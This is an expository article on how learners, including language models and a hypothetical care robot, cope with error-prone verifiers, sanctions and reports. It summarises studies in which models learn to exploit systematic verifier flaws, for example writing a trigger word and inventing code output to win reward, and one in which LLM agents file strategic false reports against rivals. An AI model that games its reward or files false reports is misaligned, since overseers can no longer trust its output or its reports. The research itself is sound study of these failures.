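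### When breaking the norm pays

In the coding experiments, programs earned reward only from the verifier, so any positive J was enough to favour right programs over wrong ones. The robot in the bedroom example also gets a reward of 2 for entering early, whatever the evaluator decides, which is why an evaluator with J = 0.6 failed to deter it at all.

The two results fit together once both rewards are in the equation. A compliant act brings −Lf on average and a violation brings g − L(1 − m), so compliance leads by LJ − g, and this quantity replaces J:

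dp/dt = −η ((LJ − g)/σ) p²(1 − p)².

With L = 3, g = 2 and J = 0.6, the lead is −0.2, and violations spread even though the evaluator is right far more often than not. With J = 0.7, the lead is +0.1, and violations slowly die out. The boundary between these outcomes has moved from J = 0 to J = g/L, which is two thirds here.

The model's original behaviour can also limit how much it learns from the verdicts. Many training runs include a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from that behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, the share of bad answers settles between zero and its original level instead of falling to zero. The lower J is, the closer the share stays to its original level. Random error then makes the final result worse even if bad answers get no extra reward.

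*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses this to explain results that seem to contradict a theory in which noise only delays learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model, but they trained with a KL penalty and for a fixed time. They also left out clipping, a limit on how far one update can move the model, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

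A care robot would usually face both kinds of competition, because it has to deliver tea on time and already has habits from earlier training. J > g/L is therefore a more realistic requirement for norm learning than J > 0.

### How well models cope with random errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured the losses from random error more finely. Their main experiments trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and scored it on 90 others. They reversed the test results for a chosen share of the groups of answers, with a new random draw each time a problem came up. Both error rates therefore equalled that share, so J is 1 minus twice the share. Without errors, the model's best score averaged 0.900, where 1 means passing every test.

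| Share of groups reversed | J | Change in best score (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | −1.2 | −5.9 to +3.5 |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | 0 | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

A run's best score can overstate its performance, so the researchers also averaged the scores from two fixed checkpoints late in training. By this measure, the loss was under 1 point at error rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%. However, the confidence interval at 20% included a loss of 2.9 points, and it covers only the variation between runs, because every run used the same 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues say their figures don't establish a general threshold for tolerable error.

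Even with half the groups reversed, the model's score rose from 0.487 before training to about 0.60. The model could still learn from the evaluator because the penalty for not presenting the answer as a block of code was never reversed.

The effect of errors also depends on which verdicts are wrong together. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses what the learner takes from that group, but it still learns the correct lesson overall as long as correct groups are more common. If ε is the share of groups reversed, this multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2ε. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) uses the same factor for random flips in a small study of school mathematics. But when Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for individual answers, which scrambles the comparison within each group, 10% error lowered the best score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group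 reversals at the same rate. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only two runs with individual reversals. A resident who misjudges one tea round and gets the next one right is making errors closer to the individual kind.

Some models tolerate much less error than others. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4 at that error rate and the theory therefore predicted at most a delay.

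A learner may even improve with verdicts that contain no information. The survey describes one experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen the test questions. A robot whose underlying model has already learned to wait after knocking might likewise start waiting during training, whatever verdicts its evaluator gives, so its progress would be poor evidence that the evaluator judges well.

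### When the errors follow a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of random and systematic errors in a verifier. The rate of random errors stays constant during training, while the rate of systematic errors can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

They gave language models sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these perfectly, so the researchers could add any errors they chose to the marking and still know the true score. The two main models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20% correct. The table gives their scores after training.

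| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
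| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo3-7B still performed much worse at the end of training when the verifier rejected half its right answers. Rejecting answers with a particular format also caused little more than a delay, because the models could stop using that format and keep learning. In an extreme case, where the verifier rejected everything written in English, Qwen learned to do its math in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify them. But if a verifier rejects every answer on some subject, the model can't learn that subject, because no change to its answers will get them accepted.

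Accepting wrong answers did far more harm when the errors followed a pattern. By about step 50 of the 500 training steps, nearly every answer passed under the 10% tolerance. From then on, right and almost-right answers earned the same reward, so the models stopped improving. The company's judge in the care home makes the same kind of mistake when it passes every bedroom entry that begins with a knock, and the robot would stop improving once it had learned to knock.

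The two trigger words have different effects because of what the model tends to write along with them. A model that begins with "Certainly" still works through the sum, but one that mentions "python" tends to write code and then invent its output, so rewarding the word also rewards made-up output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. It is negative if those answers tend to be worse than the others in their group.

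The idea was tested on 51 three-word phrases by having the verifier accept every answer that contained a given phrase. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the original answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model trained with this error ended up repeating its instructions, with a final score of 0.02. "To the result" was about as common but had a conditional advantage of +0.27, and the score levelled off at 0.68. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it appeared in only 5.9% of the original answers, and the model stopped using it before the error could do any damage, scoring 0.89.

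A verifier's error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of how training will end. In the "python" case, the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers, and J was close to 1. In another test, the researchers had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both. The verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the results were worse, probably because the models learned to guess consistently high or consistently low.

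The error also has to be dependable. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. One model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so it couldn't exploit the error either.

Egashira and colleagues tried using a perfect verifier for some training steps, much as a manager might check some of the judge's verdicts herself. Using it for one step in ten turned most of the plateaus into delays. To prevent the collapse, they had to use it for every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger, but alongside correct answers.

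All of these errors were artificial, but Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors that people had made. They took 600 examples from a widely used set of database queries and found mistakes in the reference answers of 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. In a separate mathematics experiment, they replaced the reference answers with a model's own wrong answers, so that the verifier rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. Accuracy was 8–10% lower than with correct references, and methods designed to compensate for random error didn't help. The errors of a human evaluator with a fixed misunderstanding of the norm are more like these wrong answers than like random error.

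### A good average can hide a bad fault

J is usually an average over many kinds of act, and the kinds can differ. Imagine that the care robot's evaluator has J = 0.8 on 90% of its acts. The other 10% concern bedroom doors, and there, staff who like the doors open give many of the verdicts. They miss 70% of violations and object to 50% of compliant acts, so J is −0.2. If violations are equally common in both groups, the overall figure is

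0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.70.

With a penalty of 3, an average of 0.70 suggests a deterrent of 2.1, enough to outweigh a gain of 2. But for the bedroom doors, the deterrent is 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6, so the robot loses 0.6 more by complying than by violating, even if it gains nothing from an open door. If the company raises the penalty to 10, that difference grows to 2.

The harm depends on whether the robot can tell the two kinds of act apart. If it treats them alike, it learns from the average across both and complies everywhere. If it distinguishes them, it learns to violate the norm at doors. Similarly, in Rad and colleagues' theory, J is defined separately for each question, and bad answers take over on any question where J is negative, whatever the average over all questions.

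In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) looked for this kind of damage using a real set of programming tests. The original tests, about three per problem, let some wrong programs through every time. Zhang trained one copy of a small model on 250 problems with these tests, and another with about a hundred other tests per problem. After 400 steps, the copies differed by 0.2 percentage points on new problems, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. Two other models gave similarly small differences.

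The undeserved rewards behind that average were concentrated on particular problems, and Zhang had largely predicted which ones before training by checking a few sample answers to each. About half of the programs that received these rewards were actually wrong, while most of the others had failed the extra tests only because those tests were flawed. On new problems with the same weakness, the first model improved less when trained with the original tests than with the extra ones, but the other two models did not clearly show this pattern. The wrong programs were no more common at the end of training than at the beginning. Real systematic errors can therefore be fairly harmless, at least for small models over short runs, if the model doesn't learn to produce more of what triggers them.

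### From code to norms

The deterrence formula applies to norms more readily than the measured error tolerances do. It holds for any learner that seeks the highest average reward and has the same chance of a wrong verdict each time, whether it is writing code or serving tea. The tolerance of 20% or 30% error was found in particular models that could attempt the same problem many times. Plesner and colleagues had Qwen3 8B write 16 programs each time a problem came up and compared the results, but a robot serving tea can't repeat the same occasion 16 times to learn which way the residents prefer.

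Errors in a home are also more likely to repeat. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that Rad and colleagues' theory, like several related ones, treats the verifier's errors as independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question, although some of that may only reflect the question's difficulty. Residents who share a habit or a prejudice will tend to make the same mistakes too, so asking more of them would add less information than collecting the same number of independent verdicts.

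False accusations may matter more for norms than the arithmetic results imply. Switching to Chinese did not hurt Qwen's score, because only the final number counted. But if residents wrongly scold the robot for speaking, it may learn to bring the tea in silence, which would break no rule but would leave the residents with less company.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied a case somewhat closer to norms. They trained models on medical, legal and financial questions, with other language models judging whether each answer met a list of written criteria. Some cheap judges trained models almost as well as the best judge tested. One weak judge still improved an 8-billion-parameter model on hard medical questions, but it left a smaller model scoring well below its level before training. However, the criteria were explicit and the final scores came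 from stronger language models, so the study doesn't test whether a learner can pick up a community's unwritten rules.

The evidence is narrow in other ways too. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. They found no training studies of verifiers that judge agents acting over many steps, although most norm learning involves such agents.

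Some norm learners may cope with error better than any of these models, because they infer the norm instead of following the reward. A Bayesian learner that knows its evaluator's error rates can allow for them. If m = 0.3 and f = 0.1, an accusation multiplies the odds that the act was a violation by (1 − m)/f = 7. For the bedroom doors, with m = 0.7 and f = 0.5, the factor is 0.6, so each accusation is weak evidence that the act complied. Such a learner could get the norm right from an evaluator whose J is negative, although the penalties would still give it a reason to break the norm. It would first have to know both m and f for doors specifically, which requires checking the evaluator against verdicts from another source.

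## Can a learner trust the sanctions and reports of others?

A learner can trust a sanction or a report only as far as it can tell why someone gave it. People punish those who break norms, but they also punish rivals, take revenge, follow orders and make mistakes. The Bayesian learner in the previous section could correct for an evaluator's mistakes once it knew her error rates, m and f. In practice both rates change with her motives, so one pair of rates per person isn't enough.

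### What a scolding or a silence can mean

Suppose a resident snaps at the care robot as it hands a cup to the woman beside her. She may be objecting because the robot served the tea in the wrong order. But she could say the same words because she resents the woman, is retaliating against the robot for a spilled drink, has forgotten who moved in when, or is making a complaint that the manager asked her to make.

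Suppose the resident normally has m = 0.3 and f = 0.1, so her accusation multiplies the odds of a violation by 7, as in the previous section. If a feud leads her to object to 60% of the robot's compliant acts that benefit her rival, the factor for those acts drops to 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2, and the robot can learn almost nothing from her accusations about them.

An evaluator's silence is also evidence. It multiplies the odds of a violation by m/(1 − f), where m is the share of violations she doesn't object to and f is the share of compliant acts she does object to. For the resident before the feud, this is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so her silence suggests that the robot did nothing wrong. A resident who is dozing or afraid of annoying the staff might object to only 5% of violations and never to a compliant act. Her silence would multiply the odds by 0.95, which is almost no evidence, but her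 rare objections would be conclusive.

Silence can also be a sanction, as in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, who note that online communities often remove or ignore posts without explanation. If a resident stops answering the robot's greetings, she may be punishing it, or she may not hear it because her hearing aid is off.

According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), a sanction signals what is normative to everyone who sees it or hears about it through gossip, not just its target. The paper defines a sanction by its effect, as socially caused information that reverses which of two actions a person is more likely to take. This definition leaves out motive, so a spiteful remark counts as a sanction if it has that effect. A learner that simply adjusts to sanctions would therefore adjust to spiteful ones as well as those that reflect a norm.

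People seem to treat punishment as a message that needs interpreting. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. People also consider who is sending the message. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, had participants read about invented societies in which an authority catches someone "daxing", an unfamiliar act, and takes away all, half or none of the culprit's "jats". In the first study, with 358 participants, punishment persuaded people that daxing was wrong much more when they read that the authority cared about justice than when they read that it didn't particularly care.

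The authority's relationship with the culprit also mattered. In a second study, with 535 participants, people learned more about the act when an ally of the culprit punished it or a competitor did not. This effect was only marginal when participants already knew that the authority was just. By the same reasoning, a resident who scolds the robot for serving her best friend first gives better evidence about the order in which tea should be served than one who complains whenever her rival gets a cup.

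Radkani and colleagues explain these judgments with a model in which the observer works backwards from the punishment. The observer assumes that the authority compared the possible responses by adding up their consequences:

α_self U_self + α_target U_target + α_justice U_justice.

U_self is what the authority gains or loses from the response, U_target is the harm to the culprit, and U_justice is how well the response fits the wrongness of the act. The weights α represent the authority's motives, so a high α_self means selfishness and a negative α_target means a wish to harm the culprit. The observer is uncertain about both the weights and the wrongness of the act, and updates beliefs about them together. The researchers fitted the model to the first study and used it to predict how people in two later studies would change their minds about wrongness. The predictions had a correlation of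 0.87 with the actual changes.

Because people's beliefs about an act and about the authority punishing it change together, more sanctions don't always bring people closer to agreement. In a fourth study, some participants read that daxing was harmful and others that it was harmless. Both groups then saw the authority punish it harshly on four consecutive days. Afterwards the groups still differed by about 2 points on a seven-point scale of wrongness, and they now also differed by about 1.7 points on whether the authority cared about justice. A learner that is confident an act is harmless could likewise dismiss a correct sanction as bias.

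The stories often gave participants information about the authority that a robot would have to work out for itself. The agents in Li and colleagues' NormGym don't have this problem because the sanctions there are always correct.

### People who punish good behaviour

Feuds and grudges also affect punishment in the laboratory. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities around the world (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008). Groups of four played anonymously on computers. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a group project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. If everyone contributed all their tokens, each player earned 32 tokens, but a player earned more by keeping their own tokens, whatever the others did.

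In one version, players saw what the others had contributed and could then punish them anonymously. Each token spent on punishment cost its target three tokens, and a player could spend up to ten on each target.

Players punished those who gave less than they did, and this varied fairly little between cities. Antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who gave as much as the punisher or more, varied widely. It was rare in some cities, while in others players punished generous people as harshly as stingy ones.

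Revenge seems to be one cause of antisocial punishment. Players engaged in more of it when they had received more punishment in the previous round, and this effect was highly significant in seven of the 16 cities. Players didn't know who had punished them, so they had to guess, and generous players were the most likely suspects. Someone watching would learn more about how others had treated the punisher than about what the target had done.

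Allowing punishment raised contributions in most cities, but not all. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for four of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Eleven cities showed at least weak statistical evidence of an increase, and the other five showed no significant change. When punishment was available, contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Players punished for giving little also responded less in those cities. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people have less reason to give more if they expect to be punished anyway. The deterrence formula from the previous section implies the same, because a higher f reduces J and with it the incentive to comply.

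Calling this punishment antisocial assumes that the norm is to give generously. The researchers also mention conformity as a possible motive, since some groups may punish anyone who doesn't do as the others do. In that case, some of the punishment correctly enforced a norm that outsiders hadn't expected. A learner that saw only the punishments couldn't distinguish this from a false accusation. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, but these are correlations, and the samples were of students.

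### When everyone sees the same mistake

Fair-minded people can still punish the wrong person if they are misinformed about what happened. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, added such errors to a similar game, which 339 participants played for 50 rounds in groups of three. In each round, a player either kept 20 points or contributed them, and a contribution gave each group member 10 points.

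In half of the conditions, a public record wrongly showed 10% of contributions as "no contribution". It never showed a real failure to contribute as a contribution, and everyone knew the error rate. If failing to contribute counts as the violation, the record had m = 0, f = 0.1 and J = 0.9. Groups had either no punishment, regular punishment, in which each point spent took 3 points from the target up to a limit, or strong punishment, in which each point spent took 6 points with no such limit. The table gives averages per round.

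| | Contribution, accurate record | Contribution, 10% error | Earnings, accurate record | Earnings, 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.59 | 4.04 | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Regular punishment | 12.40 | 9.60 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Strong punishment | 17.61 | 16.04 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

When the record contained errors, regular punishment still raised contributions, but players spent so much on punishing one another that they earned less than with no punishment. The drop in earnings was significant in a regression but not in a simple comparison of group averages. The gains from strong punishment roughly covered its cost.

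Ambrus and Greiner found that contributors were less likely to contribute again after others punished them. The effect was weaker, but still present, among contributors whose records were wrong, who could perhaps blame the punishment on the error. If residents scold the robot after a correct tea round, it may also become less likely to serve tea correctly.

False accusations also make up a larger share of accusations as a group behaves better. With errors in the record and strong punishment, players contributed about 80% of the time. The record wrongly showed them as not contributing in about 8% of cases and rightly did so in about 20%, so nearly three in ten accusations were false. With regular punishment, players contributed only 48% of the time, and fewer than one in ten accusations was false.

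Voting can reduce the harm from grudges. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, compared three ways of deciding on punishment, with 480 participants in groups of five. Each member decided individually, at least three of the other four members had to vote for a punishment, or one randomly chosen member decided for the group. With 10% errors in the record, average earnings per round were 50.92 points with individual punishment, 57.97 with voting and 45.93 with a single decision-maker. Voting worked better because people who wanted revenge almost never found a majority to support them.

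But voting couldn't correct errors in the record, because all the voters saw the same record. Under majority voting, these errors reduced average contributions from 36.75 to 27.58 points out of 50. A robot therefore has good reason to trust a complaint from several residents who each saw what it did, but their agreement adds much less evidence if they all heard the story from the same neighbour.

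### Taking someone's word for it

People can also state a norm outright, as in "You don't have to wait for an answer." Such a statement is more specific than a frown, but the speaker may be lying or under pressure. A formal theory of learning from this *normative testimony* weights each statement by the probability that the speaker believes it. The theory calls this weight "reliability", although it measures truthfulness rather than consistency.

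In the theory's main example, a visitor to a remote island wants to know whether its people, the Flarps, consider wearing shoes in public obligatory, forbidden or optional. The visitor's friend Mary, who now lives there, whispers in the library that you don't have to wear shoes. Later a barista, whose boss has just scolded him, shouts at a customer to put shoes on. The visitor gives Mary's statement a weight of 0.9 and the barista's 0.3, because the barista was under pressure from his boss.

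Mary's statement means that shoes may be left off, so they could be either optional or forbidden. The theory uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical account of evidence that lets one weight apply to several possibilities, so her 0.9 doesn't have to be divided between these two. The remaining 0.1 goes to "no information". The barista's statement puts 0.3 on "shoes must be worn" and 0.7 on "no information". Dempster's rule then multiplies each of Mary's weights by each of the barista's.

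| | Mary: may be left off (0.9) | Mary: no information (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Barista: must be worn (0.3) | Contradiction: 0.27 | Must be worn: 0.03 |
| Barista: no information (0.7) | May be left off: 0.63 | No information: 0.07 |

The rule discards the 0.27 assigned to contradiction and divides everything else by 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. Belief that shoes may be left off is 0.63/0.73 = 0.863, belief that they must be worn is 0.03/0.73 = 0.041, and 0.096 is left uncommitted.

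In the theory, a learner decides whether the Flarps have a norm by taking the midpoint between the belief, 0.863, and the belief plus the uncommitted weight, 0.959. The midpoint is 0.911, just above the threshold of 0.9. The learner also keeps some doubt about every speaker, so that no one person can overrule everyone else, and doesn't count the same statement twice.

These results depend on the weight given to each speaker. In the theory, the hearer should estimate how often she would say what she really believed in the same situation, then assume that the speaker is equally truthful. This is reasonable between friends with similar lives, but it works badly for a robot. A robot that isn't afraid of its boss might give the barista a weight of 0.9 as well. Its belief that shoes may be left off would then be 0.47, the same as its belief that they must be worn. The assumption can also make a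 hearer too trusting. If Mary deserved a weight of only 0.5, the belief should have been 0.41.

The experiments on punishment also count against the assumption. Students in different cities punished very differently in the same game, so a hearer from one city would have misjudged a speaker from another. Participants in Radkani and colleagues' study considered whether the authority was just and how it was related to the culprit, as well as what they would have done themselves. The theory also has an unsolved cold-start problem, because an artificial agent with no experience of human needs and fears has nothing to base its estimates on.

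Dempster's rule also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose ten employees of the same boss each say that shoes must be worn, and the visitor gives each statement a weight of 0.3. If she treats the statements as independent, their combined weight is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. Her belief that shoes must be worn rises to 0.77 despite Mary, even though she has only heard one boss's opinion ten times. People sometimes enforce norms they privately reject, as a later section explains.

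### Agents that report their rivals

Artificial agents can have reasons to make false reports too. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied language-model agents that competed for reward and could report one another for breaking rules. The sanction was removal, after which an agent earned nothing more. The agents played 15 rounds in one of three environments:

- On a simulated social media platform, 16 to 64 agents wrote posts to promote products, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourites. The researchers adapted the rules from Meta's advertising policies.
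- In a chatbot contest, also with 16 to 64 agents, pairs answered the same request and five simulated users chose the better answer. The rules came from OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use.
- In a fishery, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake that could hold 3,000 fish, and the stock could collapse if they caught too many. The rules came from a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

Half the agents in each group were good and half were bad. The researchers created some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They created others with instructions that told the agents to win at all costs, added a hint about abusing reports, or openly told them to use reports as a weapon.

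The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones, and in the social media and chatbot environments a much larger share of their reports was false. Their training had not covered reporting. When the researchers removed every agent that anyone reported, good agents were removed from these two environments almost as fast as bad ones. The agents saw a list of who had been banned but not who had reported them. A newcomer that took each ban as evidence that the banned agent had broken the rules would have learned almost nothing, because J was close to zero.

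In the fishery, the same kind of bad agent mostly made accurate reports. Agents that overfished left less for everyone else, so a bad agent benefited from reporting the real offenders. In the other two environments, an agent benefited from the removal of any competitor, guilty or not. Ye and Steinhardt see this contrast as a sign that the false reports were strategic. The contrast also means that a learner can sometimes rely on a selfish reporter, if the violation itself harms the reporter.

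Underreporting was also a problem in early chatbot trials. Agents rarely reported an opponent, even for an obvious violation, so the researchers added a reminder about reporting to every agent's instructions.

They then compared five ways of handling reports:

- *Naive* removes every agent that anyone reports.
- *Checked* has a small language model check each report first, and removes the accused agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
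- *Backfire* works like Checked but also removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- *RepVote* gives each reporter a reputation based on past reports, and checks an accused agent only when the reports against it carry enough weight.
- *EscRepVote* works like RepVote but lowers a reporter's reputation by more for each additional false report.

To score these methods, the researchers had a more capable language model judge which agents had broken a rule at any point. (A later section discusses how well it agreed with a more expensive judge.) They then plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed, round by round. The score is the area under this curve divided by the area for random removals, so 1 is no better than chance and higher is better. Each score is an average over eight runs, and the best in each row is in bold.

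| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Social media | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social media | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
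| Chatbot | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbot | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishery | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
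| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Naive did worse than chance in five of the twelve settings. Backfire worked best when bad agents constantly made false reports, because it removed any agent whose report was rejected. But against the fine-tuned chatbot agents, it had the lowest score in the table. Honest agents sometimes made mistakes, and the small model sometimes rejected accurate reports. In both cases, Backfire removed the honest reporter.

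EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in eight it needed less checking than Checked. It would be the safest choice for someone who didn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. However, the study tests enforcement rather than norm learning, because every agent had the rules in its instructions from the start.

### How reputation weights a report

In RepVote, a reporter with v valid reports and x false ones has the reputation

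ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + x).

A new reporter starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the small model checks that agent once the score reaches 2/3, so one report from a new reporter is enough to trigger a check.

Under this formula, a dishonest reporter can protect its reputation by mixing in some accurate reports. A reporter that makes one valid report for every two false ones keeps a reputation of about 1/3 however long it continues. Multiplying x by a penalty factor k lowers the reputation, but it still levels off. EscRepVote instead penalizes the first false report by k, the second by 2k, the third by 3k and so on, so the reputation keeps falling. The table shows the results for a reporter with two valid and four false reports, with k = 3.

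| Rule | Calculation | Reputation | Reports needed to trigger a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (RepVote) | 4/(3 + 2 + 4) | 0.44 | 2 |
| Threefold penalty | 4/(3 + 2 + 12) | 0.24 | 3 |
| Escalating penalty (EscRepVote) | 4/(3 + 2 + 30) | 0.11 | 6 |

The escalating penalty also lowers the trust scores of honest people who report often. After 100 reports, a resident who is right nine times out of ten would score 0.89 under the symmetric rule and 0.36 under the escalating rule. After 1,000 reports at the same accuracy, her score under the escalating rule would be 0.06. This effect would barely show in simulations of 15 rounds, but a care home that used the rule for years would need to stop counting old mistakes.

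### Who decides which reports were false

All of these formulas require the reports to be sorted into valid and false first. Ye and Steinhardt used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to sort them because they considered larger models too expensive to run at scale. They gave it the rules, the reporter's reason and the accused agent's actions in the last three rounds. They acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could try to deceive the model, but they didn't test this.

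Reputation also can't help with violations that nobody reports. And if the model that checks reports makes systematic errors, reputation can make the effects of those errors worse. Suppose a resident makes six accurate complaints about the care robot, four of them because it knocked and came in without waiting for an answer. The company's judge passes every entry that begins with a knock, so it rejects those four. She now has two reports marked valid and four marked false, so EscRepVote gives her a reputation of 0.11, the same as a liar's.

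The company could have learned of the judge's mistake from her complaints, but it now gives them so little weight that they rarely trigger a check. Other residents who make the same complaint will lose their reputations too. To find the error, the company needs a verdict from a source other than its own judge, and it could start by asking the residents whether a knock is enough.

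## What changes when a trained classifier gives the verdicts?

A trained classifier can judge everything a learner does, including acts that nobody has judged before. But it repeats its labellers' mistakes and adds its own, and a learner trained on its verdicts increasingly does what the classifier wrongly approves.

### From old verdicts to new ones

Suppose the company takes 5,000 episodes from the care robot's logs and asks residents to mark each one as compliant or as a violation. Training adjusts the classifier until its verdicts match these marks as closely as possible. The classifier then judges a new episode by its resemblance to the marked ones. If no resident has ever seen the robot enter a bedroom during a power cut, the classifier will still give a verdict on such an episode, with no sign that it is a guess.

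A trained classifier can remove the labellers' errors or add to them, depending on how common the errors are. It normally gives an act the verdict that the labellers gave to most similar acts. If residents miss a random 25% of some kind of violation, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones by three to one, and a well-trained classifier can catch every violation of that kind. At the bedroom doors in the earlier example, however, the evaluators missed 70% of violations. Most labels on those violations are wrong, so the classifier passes them all, and m rises from 70% to 100%.

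A classifier that matches its labels imperfectly adds further errors. Let J_L be Youden's index for the labels, measured against the norm, and J_C the index for the classifier, measured against the labels. If the classifier's departures from the labels have nothing to do with whether a label was right, the two losses multiply:

J = J_L × J_C.

With J_L = 0.65, as in the robot's first week, and J_C = 0.8, J is 0.52. A company that tests its classifier only on further labels from the same residents would report 0.8. (Whether those residents speak for the whole home is a separate problem.)

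### A norm made of zaps

The Classifier Norm Model, which Vinitsky and colleagues first described in 2021, gives each agent in a simulated society its own classifier. Agents show disapproval by "zapping" one another with a beam. When an agent has another in range, it can zap (labelled z = 1) or hold back (z = 0), so holding back counts as approval. The classifier's input is the context c, which is the image that the agent choosing whether to zap saw just before it chose. One image is enough because agents change colour to show what work they last did.

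From c, the classifier estimates the probability Ψ(c) of a zap. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over M such occasions:

L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))].

The classifier's loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to a zap, its loss is 0.11 when the zap comes and 2.30 when it doesn't.

The classifier's estimate, Ψ(c), then affects how the agent punishes. The agent receives a bonus α for zapping where Ψ(c) is at least 0.5 and a penalty β for zapping anywhere else. In one game, α was 0.2, β was 0.4, and a berry was worth 1 or 2. Agents therefore have a reason to punish what the group punishes and to avoid being zapped themselves.

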